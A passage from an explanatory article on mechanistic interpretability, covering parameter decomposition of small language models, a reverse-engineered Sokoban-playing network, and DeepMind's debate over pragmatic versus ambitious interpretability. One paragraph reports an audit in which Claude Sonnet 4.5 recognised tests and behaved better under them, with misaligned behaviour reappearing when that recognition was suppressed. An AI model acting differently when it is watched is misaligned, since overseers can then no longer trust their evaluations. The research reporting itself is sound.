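- Switching off the other parts, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The third requirement is stricter than an ordinary ablation, which removes all the supposedly irrelevant parts together. Suppose one part raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit, so the method has to count both as needed. The requirement also rules out decompositions with a separate part for every training text. Each part could reproduce the right output on its own text, but the output would be wrong if the others were partly on. There are too many combinations to try them all, so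 training uses random ones along with ones chosen by an adversary, a search program that tries to disrupt the output as much as possible.

Researchers first tried parameter decomposition on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that in one such network, with 100 input features, the method finds 100 mechanisms in the first matrix, one for each feature. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) recovered the expected two-step circuit from a toy model with induction heads, and found parts for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2 small. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) used a related method to split one attention block of a story-writing model with 8 million parameters into 100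 pieces. Most seemed to correspond to something recognisable, such as a phrase or a point of grammar, but the reconstruction error was 40%.

### A whole language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the four layers of a small language model. These matrices contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. The rest are in the embedding and unembedding, which they did not decompose. The decomposition produced 9,972 active parts, of which the model needs about 205 at each position in a text.

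To see how much of the model these parts capture, the researchers measured its loss with different parts switched on. They also worked out how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

| Parts switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with the others partly on at random | 2.84 | 27% |
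| Only parts with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The small increases in loss matter because late in training even a tiny improvement takes a lot of computation. A model that runs only on the parts identified as important is about as good as the original was after a tenth of its training. The adversary, which searches for harmful combinations, does much more damage. After 20 steps of searching, the average divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, where zero means no difference. After 160 steps it was 25, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to a search of that length.

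They then traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", which it gives a probability of 0.586. One pathway uses attention to the previous token to carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost". Another detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns that could follow it. The two pathways consist of six parts, and with only those switched on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

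This would be an excellent result by the standards of most circuit research, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when the adversary could switch the other parts partly on or off. A version chosen to withstand the adversary needed 150 parts, and its probability still fell to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to understand all 150. They conclude that the six parts are enough to produce "her" but leave out much of the computation, including whatever holds back other words.

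They treat a circuit that does better than the whole model as a warning sign. Nanda and colleagues' ablations also improved the modular addition network, but that task has one right answer, so anything that favours another answer is a flaw. A language model should leave some probability for "his" or "the", and an explanation that removes it has lost part of what the model does.

Previous-token heads supply information to induction heads. One head in the second layer attends mostly to the previous token, but the decomposition also shows that the parts responsible extend over several heads, so studying one head at a time would reveal only a piece of the mechanism. Removing a single part of the query weights greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query parts had little effect.

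As a further test, the researchers edited one part by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked but had more side effects than conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples. The researchers say they picked this task because a small number of parts seemed to deal only with emoticons.

The researchers therefore have a list of parts for nearly the whole model and a partial account of how some of those parts interact on a few prompts. Their graphs show how strongly one part influences another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could run the graph in place of the model. This explanation is less complete than that of the modular addition transformer, in which a formula could replace most of the neurons.

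### Decomposing only what matters for one kind of input

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so Vigouroux and Sharkey proposed recovering only the mechanisms that handle chosen inputs. A single catch-all component in each matrix holds everything else. The adversary can switch this component off on the chosen inputs, so the smaller components must be able to process those inputs without it. It stays on for all other inputs. In the toy network with 100 features, they targeted three features and recovered exactly the three mechanisms that process them.

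They applied this to CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. They found 1,638 parts, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model with only these parts behaved fairly similarly to the original on CSS but failed on everything else, often repeating "the" when given English.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. Programmers usually import the Python libraries numpy and pandas under the short names "np" and "pd", and the model had memorised both. When the researchers swapped the output directions of two pairs of parts, the model gave each library the other's short name. Its predictions on other text hardly changed. The swap is good evidence that the parts are labelled correctly, because training had never optimised them to be exchangeable.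 However, as the researchers point out, short memorised phrases are an easy target. A network may also have backup mechanisms that this method misses.

It is also unclear how consistently decomposition finds the same parts. Two targeted decompositions of the smaller model that started from different random values largely matched, especially in the directions the parts read. For the full decomposition, the average similarity between the closest matches was only about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions.

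### Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

A network that plays Sokoban is harder to explain than one that does modular addition. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push may make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error. It has three convolutional layers, which it runs three times per step. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid the size of the board. The described architecture implies at least 330,000 weights in these layers alone.

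Many channels turned out to stand for a direction. If the "right" channel is active on a square, a box on that square will be pushed right at some point. Together, such channels hold the network's plan, which it constructs as follows:

1. Weights that read the picture of the board activate squares next to boxes and targets.
2. Small grids of weights extend these beginnings a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
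3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same grids carry these back along the path and erase the stretch that leads to a dead end.
4. Where two directions compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Of the 96 channels, 59 hold paths and 16 represent the next move or the positions of objects. Taufeeque and colleagues could find no pattern in the other 21. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the path channels' larger effect isn't only because there are more of them. Edits to the channels for box and player movement changed the next move as intended 88.1% of the time.

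Although the network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, the researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by making its path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. They also found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different starting points.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network "partially" reverse-engineered, but they know of no more detailed description of a network this complex. Their account covers how the network plans, from the picture to the chosen move. The main tests check the channel labels and the role of particular weights. This is weaker evidence than showing that the described procedure could solve levels without the 21 unexplained channels.

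### Whether full explanation is still the right goal

Nanda, who worked on modular addition, now leads the Google DeepMind team that has given up on complete explanations. He co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with Sharkey, Chughtai and many others. Sharkey went on to develop parameter decomposition, so the disagreement is between people who have worked closely together.

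*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the DeepMind team now picks a measurable task connected to the safety of advanced AI and tries the simplest method first. The team sees near-complete reverse-engineering as still far out of reach, and thinks the useful results so far have come from very incomplete understanding. It also worries about research that has no clear test of success. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features, but in hindsight it couldn't tell what a better score meant. The team had also predicted that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and when tested, that prediction mostly failed.

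The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to argue that simple steering can work better than complex methods. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it had also become better at recognising tests. Without needing a full explanation of the model, researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

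Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the ambitious approach is not dead. He argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on, and that circuits are becoming simpler and more faithful. A reader of the DeepMind post objected that nobody could have predicted the practical uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. Another reader answered that most progress comes from modest steps.

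DeepMind's team doesn't rule out that the ambitious approach could succeed with more time, and doesn't want everyone to abandon it. Gao and colleagues accept that their method can't fully interpret the largest models. The two groups mainly disagree about whether researchers are likely to overcome the obstacles to scaling.

### The obstacles to scaling

The most obvious obstacle is labour. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of their three circuits, even though they chose tasks that looked simple and automated the pruning. They hope that AI systems will take over the interpretation, and suspect that a lack of good units to describe has held automation back. Parameter decomposition already automates the search for mechanisms, and in toy networks it has found ones that researchers knew were there. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes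 a pipeline for explaining single weights, which succeeds for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models and far less often in ordinary models.

Finding the parts is easier to automate than explaining them. Some of the automatically written labels that Bushnaq and colleagues used were wrong or incomplete. One set missed that two parts tend to be active just after the first token of a text, which the researchers noticed by looking at examples. The toy tests check whether a program has recovered the right parts, but not whether it can describe what they do together.

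There has been clearer progress on superposition, a more technical obstacle. Sparse training reduces it, although in more complex tasks some concepts still spread over several components that also do other work. Gao and colleagues think much wider models might fix this, or that a little sharing may be efficient. Bushnaq and colleagues found that making eight times as many parts available to their method barely changed the number it used, which stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With the feature-finding methods they compared, the number used grew roughly in line with the number available. This suggests that the parts their method finds reflect something about the network and not just the method's settings.

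Errors are harder to deal with. Compact proofs failed when small unexplained errors might have reinforced one another, and an explanation assembled from thousands of parts faces a similar danger. Bushnaq and colleagues address this by requiring that unneeded parts can be on or off in any combination. If this holds, the parts that explain one input can be added to those that explain another, and the combined set still works for both. In practice it holds only against a weak adversary. Nobody knows how much robustness is enough, but a perfect score may be the wrong aim, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random interference from unused parts even when the decomposition is correct.

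Researchers tend to report the cases that work. They chose the three circuits, the emoticons and the short names for Python libraries because these looked manageable. The 16-fold reduction in circuit size is better evidence because it is an average over all 20 tasks, and so is the CSS experiment because it covered a whole kind of text. But all 20 tasks are simple by design. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. This could be a problem at any size, since researchers have still not managed to explain the 432-parameter network.
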